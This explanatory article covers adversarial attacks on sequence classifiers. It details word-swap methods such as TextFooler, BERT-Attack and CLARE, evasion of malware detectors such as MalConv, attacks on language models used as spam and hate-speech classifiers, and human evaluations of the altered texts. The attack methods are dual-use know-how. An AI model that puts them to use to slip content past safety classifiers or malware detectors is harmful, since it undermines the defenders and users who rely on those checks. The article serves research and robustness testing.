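# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and malware detectors: what may be changed and who notices

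## What is an adversarial example for a sequence model?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. The difference between the original input and the altered one is the perturbation. The idea is older than today's neural networks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists demonstrations from 2004 against spam filters in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently worked out how to find such inputs by optimisation. Szegedy's group applied it to image classifiers, where the altered picture can look identical to the original, and most of the research that followed also dealt with images.

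A text classifier might sort film reviews into positive and negative, while a malware detector sorts programs into malicious and benign (harmless). Many systems of both kinds are sequence models, which take an ordered list of items, called tokens, and use the order. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a byte of a file, or an API call, which is a running program's request to the operating system, for instance to write a file.

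### From words to a score

A neural network does arithmetic, so tokens must first become numbers. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes a film-review classifier small enough to follow from end to end. Its dictionary has 10,000 common words and one catch-all entry for every other word. Each word in a review becomes its integer key in the dictionary, and each key becomes an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that represents the word as a position in a space of 128 dimensions. A review of average length, 71 words, enters the network as a table of 71 rows and 128 columns.

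The network goes through the rows in order. In a simple recurrent network, a state h carries information from one step to the next:

h(t) = φ( w_in · x(t) + w · h(t−1) + b )

Here x(t) is the embedding of word number t, the weights w_in and w and the constant b are learned in training, and φ is a function that squashes the result into a fixed range. Because the sum includes the previous state h(t−1), the effect of "good" can depend on whether "not" came before it. Papernot and colleagues used a refined version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), with a memory cell that helps the network keep or drop earlier information. Their classifier averages the features the LSTM extracts across the review, and a last layer turns the average into probabilities for "positive" and "negative". Without any attack, it labelled every training review correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews.

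Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, handle order differently. They add information about position to the embeddings, then use a mechanism called self-attention to recompute each token's vector from the vectors of the tokens around it. The input is still a sequence of token vectors, and the output is still a score for each class.

### Programs as sequences

Malware detectors can use static analysis, which examines a program without running it, or dynamic analysis, which runs the program, usually in an isolated environment called a sandbox, and records what it does. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. Static analysis is safe and takes little computation, but malware authors can compress or encrypt a file to change its bytes without changing its behaviour. Behaviour is harder to change without stopping the program from doing its damage.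 But running every suspicious file takes time and computing power, and some malware detects the sandbox and behaves differently there.

In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) presented MalConv, a static detector that treats a whole Windows program as one sequence of about two million bytes. MalConv is a convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the sequence and uses order within each filter's window. It gives each byte value a learned embedding, as a text model does with words. Feeding in the bytes directly as numbers from 0 to 255 would wrongly imply that some values are intrinsically closer to each other than others, when the same byte can be part of an instruction, a letter in a function's name or a piece of an image. According to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), the embedding has eight numbers, and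 128 filters each examine the file in windows of 500 bytes. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so at most 128 windows contribute to the verdict on the file.

Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, adapted a transformer to detect malware from only the first 50,000 bytes of a program. On 30,233 test files, it missed 245 of 17,211 malicious programs and raised 253 false alarms on 13,022 benign ones. Nobody had altered these files to fool the model, so the results are little evidence of how it would handle files altered for that purpose.

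In dynamic analysis, the sequence is a call trace, the ordered record of a program's API calls. Qu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences*, divide the contents of each entry into the call's name, text such as file names, integers whose meaning depends on their field, and memory addresses. Specialists can encode each kind of field separately, or they can train the network on the whole record as text. Qu and colleagues found that separate encoding generally did better, especially with few training samples. They also found that models often relied on memory addresses and similar values, which change from one run to the next, so a high score need not mean that the model has identified the harmful part of the program.

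The detector in *Nebula* (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach. It first replaces one-off values in the sandbox report, such as specific internet addresses, with generic placeholders. It then splits the report into tokens, embeds them, adds their positions and passes them through a transformer to produce a malware score. Large language models can now process such reports directly. When Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro reports on 500 malicious and 500 benign programs, it detected 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the benign programs, far too many for practical use. They got better results by having the model write detection rules, which they could check against known benign programs.

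Commercial products chain these methods. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, describe a typical order in which products first check lists of known malware and fixed signatures, then apply machine learning to the file, and finally use behavioural detection for whatever the earlier stages could not settle. They also found that laboratory results can overstate how well detectors work in practice. Methods that caught about 95% of malware in sandbox tests, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, caught about 17% on traces from real users' machines. Training on traces from such machines raised the figure to about 49%.

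In each of these classifiers, an encoder turns the sequence x into a vector, and a final stage turns the vector into a score s(x). For malware, s(x) is the estimated probability that the program is malicious. The label f(x) is "malicious" if s(x) reaches a threshold τ and "benign" otherwise. Raising τ reduces false alarms but lets more malware through.

### The search for the smallest change

With this notation an attack becomes an optimisation problem. In their survey, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the standard form, which goes back to Szegedy and Biggio:

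find the smallest r such that f(x + r) ≠ f(x) and x + r ∈ D

The perturbation is r, and D is the set of legal inputs. For an image, D contains every grid of pixel values within the permitted range.

The formula leaves out the true class, so it would accept a change that turns a positive review into a negative one. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, illustrates word replacement with such a change, replacing "best" with "worst" in a sentence about a movie. A classifier that changes its answer there is correct, so by the usual definition the new sentence is not an adversarial example. For images, requiring the smallest change avoids this problem, because a change too faint to see cannot turn a cat into a dog. But a small change to a text or program can alter what it means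 or does, so D must be restricted to altered reviews that keep their meaning and altered malware that still runs and does its harm. Much of the difficulty in both fields lies in specifying what D contains.

Solving the problem directly is hard because the label changes abruptly, so a small step that leaves it unchanged does not indicate whether the next step will change it. Attackers therefore use a loss function J, a smooth measure of how far the model's output is from the correct label y. The gradient of J with respect to the input lists, for each input number, the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to choose how to change the input.

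Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a recipe with a single step:

r = ε · sign( ∇ₓJ(x, y) )

The attack changes every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. In the best-known illustration, a photograph of a panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The change was invisible, but it made the classifier mislabel the image.

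Such faint changes succeed because they add up. Suppose part of the model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. With an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, each input adds only about 0.00007 to the sum, but together they add more than 10. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this reasoning to apply to them. Their results were consistent with this. With a larger ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits.

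### Why the recipe fails for words and calls

Making an adversarial example through small perturbations requires inputs that can change gradually, such as a pixel that can be made slightly darker. A word or an API call can only be replaced with a different one.

The gradient still exists. Papernot and colleagues computed it for recurrent networks by unrolling the loop into a chain with one link for each step of the sequence. But it is a gradient with respect to the embeddings, and following it almost certainly leads to a point in the 128-dimensional space that matches no word, since the dictionary's 10,000 words correspond to only 10,000 points. Byte models have the same problem. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) explains that the step mapping each byte to its embedding is not differentiable, so a gradient computed on the embeddings cannot be carried back to the bytes in the file.

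Papernot and colleagues got around this by choosing, for a given position, the dictionary word closest to the direction of the gradient. Repeating this step changed the classifier's answer on all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of about nine words in 71. The procedure did not check grammar or meaning, and one successful example began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which no reader would take for normal English.

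When gradients are only a rough guide to which word changes will work, the attacker has to search through the possible changes. For a 71-word review and a 10,000-word dictionary, there are about 710,000 ways to replace one word and nearly 250 billion ways to replace two.

It is also no longer obvious what counts as a small change. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this in their survey with *WriteFile*, the Windows call that writes data to a file. It could be replaced with *ReadFile*, a different operation on the same medium, or with *RegSetValueEx*, a similar operation on a different medium (the registry, where Windows stores its settings). There is no natural scale for deciding which change is smaller, and whether the program would still work is a separate question.

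The simplest way to measure the size of a change is to count the altered positions, but this treats every replacement as equal. Distance between embeddings is a finer measure, and Qu and colleagues place API calls in such a space using a method first developed for words. However, two calls are close in this space if they tend to occur in similar surroundings, even if they do different things. Words have the same problem, since "good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences.

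Another difference is that every edit to a text is visible, whereas a perturbation to an image can be too small to see. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that people easily notice a changed letter or word, that a spelling checker may repair it before the text reaches the model, and that deleting one negation can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

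### What the attacker knows, and which error counts

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can use them to compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and typically submits inputs and observes the model's outputs. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind, and says white-box attacks are of interest because they can be used to test a system against the worst case.

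Some systems targeted by black-box attacks return a score, while others return only a label. NIST counts attacks that use scores as black-box, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues call them gray-box and keep "black-box" for attacks that use only labels. When the inputs are numbers, an attacker can use scores to estimate the gradient by moving one number slightly up and down and comparing the results. Words and calls can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker has to try whole replacements and see how the score changes. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and submit the results to the real target. This often works because different models tend to make similar mistakes.

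Researchers usually count errors in both directions for film reviews, but malware research has concentrated on malicious programs that pass as benign, because someone who writes malware wants it to get through. In the notation above, these attacks are changes that bring s(x + r) below τ. In their 2019 paper, Rosenberg and colleagues set aside the opposite case, a benign program altered to look malicious, because it "makes no sense in real-life".

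A saboteur could want a malware detector to flag harmless files, even if an ordinary malware author would not. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) finds that research has looked only at disguised malware, and studies harmless files altered to set off the detector. Such files do no damage themselves, but they cause false alarms, which can block legitimate software and cost its makers money. Over time, users may stop trusting the antivirus product.

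## How are adversarial texts built by swapping words?

Early methods for swapping words each came with their own code and test data, which made the methods hard to compare. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divided attacks into four parts and rebuilt 16 published methods from shared components.

The goal function checks whether the attack succeeded. An attack on a classifier usually succeeds if the classifier outputs any label other than the correct one, though an attacker can also aim for a particular label. The transformation generates candidate texts, for example by replacing a word with a synonym from a thesaurus. The constraints reject candidates that differ too much from the original, so in practice they define D, the set of legal inputs in the optimisation problem above. The search method determines which candidates the attack tries, and in what order.

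In an example from Morris and colleagues, a classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence but "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence. The attack's goal was to change the label, and its transformation was a synonym swap. Its constraints required the new word to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, and its search had to find the word whose replacement would change the label.

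### From gradients to synonyms

Of these four parts, the gradient-guided attack by Papernot and colleagues had a goal, a transformation and a search, but almost no constraints. It could substitute any dictionary word, and they left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

The more serious gap is that the method does not check whether a swap changes the review's meaning. Rosenberg and colleagues give the invented example of replacing "best" with "worst", which reverses the true label. The method would allow this swap and even tend to choose it, because the gradient points towards words that lower the score of the current class, and in a good sentiment classifier negative words lower the "positive" score most. Even a classifier that labelled every film review correctly would be counted as failing under this attack. A success rate of 100% can therefore include both real errors and correct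 labels for reviews whose meaning has changed, and only someone who reads the texts can tell them apart.

Adding constraints to a gradient attack weakens it. Morris and colleagues ran a version of HotFlip, a gradient attack from 2017, that limited the number of changed words and accepted only replacements with a similar word vector and the same part of speech. This version cut a small LSTM sentiment classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 64.6%. TextFooler, a later attack that uses no gradients, cut the same classifier's accuracy to 2.2%.

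Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, describe an attack that needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradient. The attack looks for synonyms in a space of word vectors. Ordinary vectors put "good" close to "bad", so the attack uses vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart.

To make one swap, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and takes up to eight of its nearest neighbours. A language model scores how well each fits the surrounding words, and the attack keeps the best four. It then swaps in whichever of these most increases the classifier's score for the wrong label.

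Single swaps often fail, so Alzantot and colleagues combined them with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. The attack creates 60 versions of the review, each with one swap.
2. It scores every version by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label.
3. It carries the best version over and picks pairs of parents to produce the rest of the next generation, favouring high scorers.
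4. Each child takes every word at random from one parent or the other, and then receives a new swap.
5. The process stops when a version changes the label, or after 20 generations.

This attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews against an LSTM trained on reviews from the film site IMDB, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Making the same kind of swap greedily, one after another, succeeded on only 52% and changed more words. In one review, the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" to "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors", along with two smaller changes. The classifier went from 78% confidence in "negative" to 60% confidence in "positive". This exposes a real error, unlike the swap of "best" for "worst", because "horrific" is at least as negative as "terrible".

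Short texts were harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues also tested textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences they altered averaged nine words, so a 25% cap on changed words allowed about two changes. The attack succeeded 70% of the time.

### One sentence through TextFooler

The genetic search is slow because it scores dozens of versions in every generation. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with a single pass through the text, starting with the words that most affect the classifier's output. Its attack, TextFooler, became a standard test, and half of the 16 attacks in TextAttack use this type of search.

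One example is a sentence from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack targets an LSTM that returns a score for each label.

TextFooler begins by ranking the words. It deletes each one in turn, submits the shortened sentence and records how far the score for the correct label y falls:

importance of word i = F_y(X) − F_y(X without word i)

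If the deletion alone changes the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score. The ranking takes about one query per word, so about a dozen here. TextFooler then drops common function words such as "the" from the ranking, because replacing them would damage the grammar.

Next, it looks for substitutes for the remaining words, in order of importance. For "contrived", it collects up to 50 of the nearest words in the counter-fitted space, all with a similarity of at least 0.7, and discards any that are a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a second neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to estimate how close the new sentence is in meaning to the old one. It discards candidates that score below a threshold.

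TextFooler submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them change the label, it picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that most reduces the score for the correct label and moves on to the next word. In this example, the classifier gave the opposite label after three swaps: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." "Estranged" was not replaced, either because the attack succeeded before reaching it or because no substitute both passed the checks and lowered the score.

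Jin and colleagues also attacked BERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular task. Its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews. An LSTM's accuracy on IMDB reviews fell from 89.8% to 0.3%, with only 5.1% of the words changed. Making the classifier call a real news article fake was easy, but making it call a fake one real was much harder.

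Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues chose the same number of words at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. The sentence encoder mainly affects the quality of the text. Without it, accuracy fell further, to 6.2%, but the substitutions became stranger. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the full attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", while the version without the encoder replaced it with "diction".

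Jin and colleagues list several mistakes that even the full attack makes. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "show" and "testify" are synonyms only in some contexts. Other swaps cause problems only in certain tasks. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely affect the sentiment of a review, but in an entailment task it changes the correct label, because "a girl is running" does not follow from a sentence about a kid.

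### Letting a language model propose the words

A synonym list doesn't account for the sentence around a word. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that the nearest synonym of "poor" may be "broke", which makes no sense in "The restaurant service was poor". In 2020, three groups used masked language models to find substitutes. These models, such as BERT, learn by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, so their suggestions usually fit the sentence.

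A word that fits the sentence can still change its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) note in *BAE* that the model may predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good", which is just as grammatical. Their attack therefore keeps only candidates that the sentence encoder scores as similar to the original and, when it replaces a word, only those with the same part of speech.

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used BERT to suggest replacements for a word while leaving the original word visible instead of masking it. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", the remaining words fit "dog" just as well. Leaving "cat" visible keeps BERT's suggestions closer to the original meaning. BERT still does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks they removed antonyms with a dictionary.

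BERT-Attack needed fewer changes and fewer queries than earlier attacks. On Yelp reviews, it reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, using 273 queries per review. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 6.6%, but changed 12.8% of the words and used 743 queries. The genetic attack reduced it only to 31.0%, with more than 6,000 queries.

BAE can also insert words, which strengthened the attack more than better replacements did. On Amazon reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 96% to 36% when BAE could only replace words, a weaker attack than TextFooler, which lowered accuracy to 30%. When BAE could either replace or insert at each position, accuracy fell to 11%. BAE's texts also read better than TextFooler's. TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE, using only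 replacements, changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises".

CLARE, the attack that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced, adds a third operation: it can merge two neighbouring words into one. At each position it considers a replacement, an insertion and a merger. A candidate word z must satisfy two conditions:

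p(z | surrounding words) > k and sim(original text, altered text) > ℓ

Here p is the probability the masked language model gives the word, and sim is the similarity measured by the sentence encoder. From the words that pass, CLARE picks the one that leaves the lowest score for the correct label. Raising k and ℓ makes the texts more fluent and more faithful, but the attack succeeds less often.

### Automatic stand-ins for meaning

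No attack can ask a person about every candidate, so all these methods rely on automatic measures, both to filter candidates and to judge the finished texts. For words and sentences alike, the usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing word vectors this way measures how similar two words are in general, while comparing the outputs of a sentence encoder is meant to show whether two whole texts have the same meaning.

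Neither use tests whether the result is normal English. For this, researchers often use perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text of n words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(word i | earlier words) )

A perplexity of 60 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words. A grammar checker such as LanguageTool can also count the errors an attack has added.

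Li, Zhang and colleagues applied all these measures to attacks on a BERT classifier that sorts news items by topic. The original texts had a perplexity of 62.8.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors per text | Encoder similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| TextFooler with a language-model filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
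| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

CLARE scores best in every column, but some of the measures favour it. It chooses words with one language model, and perplexity is computed with another. The similarity scores come from the same encoder that CLARE uses as a filter. An attack that searches thousands of candidates for those that pass a test will tend to find texts that the test wrongly accepts, and repeating the test will not reveal these errors.

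The sentence encoder has several weaknesses. Jin and colleagues found that its scores closely tracked the share of changed words, with r-squared values of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for entailment. They took this as a sign that both measures work, but it also suggests that the encoder adds little to a simple word count, which cannot distinguish "terrible" from "bad" as a replacement for "poor". They also found the encoder less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts under about 20 words. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that inserting a word next to each replacement raised the similarity score, although human readers rated the results as less natural.

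Some newer evaluations use large language models to judge altered texts. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o assessed short film reviews that five attacks had altered to fool BERT. It labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly, but it gave the altered ones their original label in only 61% to 66% of cases and rated 28% to 38% of them as fluent. These percentages alone don't show whether the attacks changed the meaning of many reviews or fooled GPT-4o as well as BERT.

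Success rates are also hard to compare across papers because they depend on the attack and its constraints as well as the classifier. In Jin and colleagues' test on news topics, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, a success rate of about 87%. TextFooler's rate in the table above is 56%, for a separately trained BERT and texts of at most 100 words. The choice of attack matters at least as much. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler succeeded against a BERT classifier 67% of the time and another attack, A2T, only 25% of the time on the same data.

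### Misspellings

Other attacks alter characters instead of whole words. DeepWordBug, from 2018, inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes letters in the most important words, and it limits the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes. This works on older classifiers because they treat a misspelled word that isn't in their dictionary as "unknown", while a reader still recognises it. On the small LSTM that Morris and colleagues tested, DeepWordBug reduced accuracy from 77.3% to 23.5%. Misspellings are more likely than synonyms to preserve the meaning, but they are easier to spot.

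Language models that split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces are harder to fool with misspellings, but heavy misspelling can still sharply lower their accuracy. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), DeepWordBug was largely ineffective against large language models answering multiple-choice questions. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested Qwen3-30B, with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off, on school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy was 94% on clean text, 48% at the lowest of four typo levels and 1% at the highest. These typos were not adversarial, and the task was solving problems, not classification.

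### How much of the weakness remains

Small fine-tuned classifiers are about as vulnerable to word swaps as they were in 2019. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran TextFooler against three such models on sentences from film reviews:

| Model | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.5% | 6.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.8% | 7.8% |
| DeBERTa | 95.2% | 8.6% |

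RoBERTa and DeBERTa, later relatives of BERT, lose almost all of their advantage under attack. Some of these "errors" will be texts whose meaning TextFooler changed, so the figures overstate the weakness, but the same objection applies to the results from 2019. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports that synonyms and paraphrases also remained among the hardest changes to withstand in a competition for detectors of machine-written text, even for teams that had the code used to make these changes.

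These attacks depend on querying the classifier many times. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) allowed attackers at most ten queries per text. Under that limit, TextFooler's success rate was no higher than 0.2% on any of eight datasets, which covered tasks such as detecting spam and toxic comments. This is unsurprising because TextFooler uses about one query per word just to rank the words, and it needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of 20 words.

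An attacker can avoid querying the target model by preparing the text on a substitute model. TextFooler's examples transfer poorly. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that had fooled one model and tested them on another, which still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. Attacks designed to transfer between models do better. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports a success rate of 97.9% on IMDB reviews against a BERT classifier protected by the SHIELD defence. It also outperformed earlier transfer attacks on the large language models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5.

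Large language models can classify texts without any training for the task by following an instruction such as "Is this message spam?". In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An earlier attack that made typos, swapped synonyms or paraphrased the text without a plan for each case succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. Guided rewriting, in which a language model revised the text in response to the classifier's answers, succeeded against GPT-4o between 47% and 97% of the time, depending on the dataset.

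The low figure is good evidence that unguided changes no longer work on models of this size. It is weaker evidence about TextFooler or BERT-Attack, which use the classifier's scores to choose every swap. The high figures also need caution, because a language model also judged whether the meaning had survived. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to some texts that kept only fragments of the original message. A rewritten insult that GPT-4o no longer classifies as hate speech may simply have become milder. Both models date from 2024, so the results do not show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

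Making a model larger does not seem to be enough to protect it from these attacks. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, BAE's word swaps lowered the scores of large language models far more than misspellings did, and in several runs the largest model in a family lost the most accuracy. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a reward model, which scores chatbot answers by quality. The version with 3 billion parameters was generally harder to fool than the 1 billion and 8 billion versions.

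## Do readers notice the swapped words?

The success rates in the previous section count every altered text that changed a classifier's answer and passed the attack's automatic filters, whether or not a reader would accept it. When researchers show these texts to people, the readers find that many of the texts look as though a computer has changed them or no longer fit their original label.

### Four constraints and a line of Shakespeare

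Researchers who design attacks differ in what they try to leave intact. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sorted these aims into four constraints and showed how to break each one, using the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
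| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Few characters differ from the original | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Readers do not suspect a change | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The line with "gonna" keeps the meaning, but a reader who knows Shakespeare would doubt it's genuine, since the word was first recorded in 1806.

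A word swap that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label too, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The opposite is more common in film reviews, where replacing "terrible" with "bad" weakens the criticism but leaves the review negative. Validity, meaning whether people still give a text its original label, is therefore a different test from whether the meaning stays the same, and for sentiment it is usually easier to pass.

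A computer can check overlap exactly by counting edits, but non-suspicion depends on who is reading and where. A sentence that would pass in a young child's homework might stand out in an academic paper. Some readers don't mind alterations. For example, people who download an illegally shared PDF may know that someone has changed the file to get it past a filter, and only care that they can read it.

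### What happens to TextFooler under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues then tested two attacks designed to meet these constraints. They ran TextFooler against BERT on three sets of reviews, and the genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB reviews.

Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the original and altered texts were. Readers may call two texts similar because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one of TextFooler's failures, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the new version as negative, as most readers would.

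The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, it flagged "a" before a plural 294 times, compared with 20 times in the originals. One altered film review began "A grates, lanky flick".

In a test of suspicion, judges saw a shuffled mix of real one-sentence reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, and guessed which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

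Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They asked people to judge texts at different levels of similarity and set the thresholds where readers generally agreed that the meaning was preserved. The minimum similarity was 0.9 between a word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered texts. They also rejected any change that added an error detected by LanguageTool. The table compares the original attack with the stricter version, TFAdjusted. SNLI and MNLI are entailment datasets, for which they did not collect ratings.

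| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. Judges also found the altered reviews harder to spot, and correctly labeled reviews as real or altered 58.8% of the time.

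Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to synonym swaps when the swaps have to preserve meaning and grammar. The fall in attack success probably overstates their robustness, because a filter strict enough to keep out nearly all bad texts also rejects some good ones. Most of the fall comes from the word-similarity requirement. Dropping it and keeping the other two requirements raised success on short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while dropping only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. Morris and colleagues did not ask readers about the texts that the word-similarity requirement had excluded, so some of those may have been fair tests of the classifier.

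Some real errors remain under the stricter rules. BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative but switched to positive when "film" became "films", though any reader would still see the review as negative.

The same experiments showed that TextFooler's higher reported success rate than the genetic attack came from accepting worse texts, not from a better search. Under identical constraints, the genetic search did slightly better, at 95.0% against 91.1% with the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

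### A survey of 378 readers

Most attack papers that included human judges used very few. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reviewed this work and found only six papers that had checked both whether texts kept their label and whether they looked natural. Five of the six had fewer than ten participants. The TextFooler paper used two, and the BERT-Attack paper three.

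Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 adults, about half through a paid survey platform and the rest through university networks and social media. Of the participants, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency. The texts came from IMDB, Yelp and short film reviews, and nine word-swapping attacks had altered them to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

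The questionnaire had three parts:

1. Participants read ten texts one at a time, five altered and five original, and never both versions of the same text. For each, they chose a positive or negative label, judged the grammar and clarity, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. They read four more altered texts, with the exact number of changed words given, and picked that many words.
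3. They saw the same four texts next to the originals and judged whether the attack had added grammatical errors or changed the meaning.

In the first part, participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. In the altered texts they suspected, they found 45.28% of the changed words. In the second part, where they knew how many words to look for, they found 52.38%.

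### Why the originals matter

Readers disagreed with the official label of 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the unaltered ones. Some disagreement is expected even without an attack, because a short passage from a review can be mixed, sarcastic or unclear out of context. The attacks account for the difference of about 17 percentage points, so the figure for altered texts alone would overstate how often they changed the sentiment.

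The 21.43% is likewise the baseline for suspicion. Real reviews contain clumsy phrases, and participants who have just read a definition of computer-altered text will look for them. An attack whose texts drew suspicion at that rate would be as natural as ordinary writing, but none of the nine attacks came close to it.

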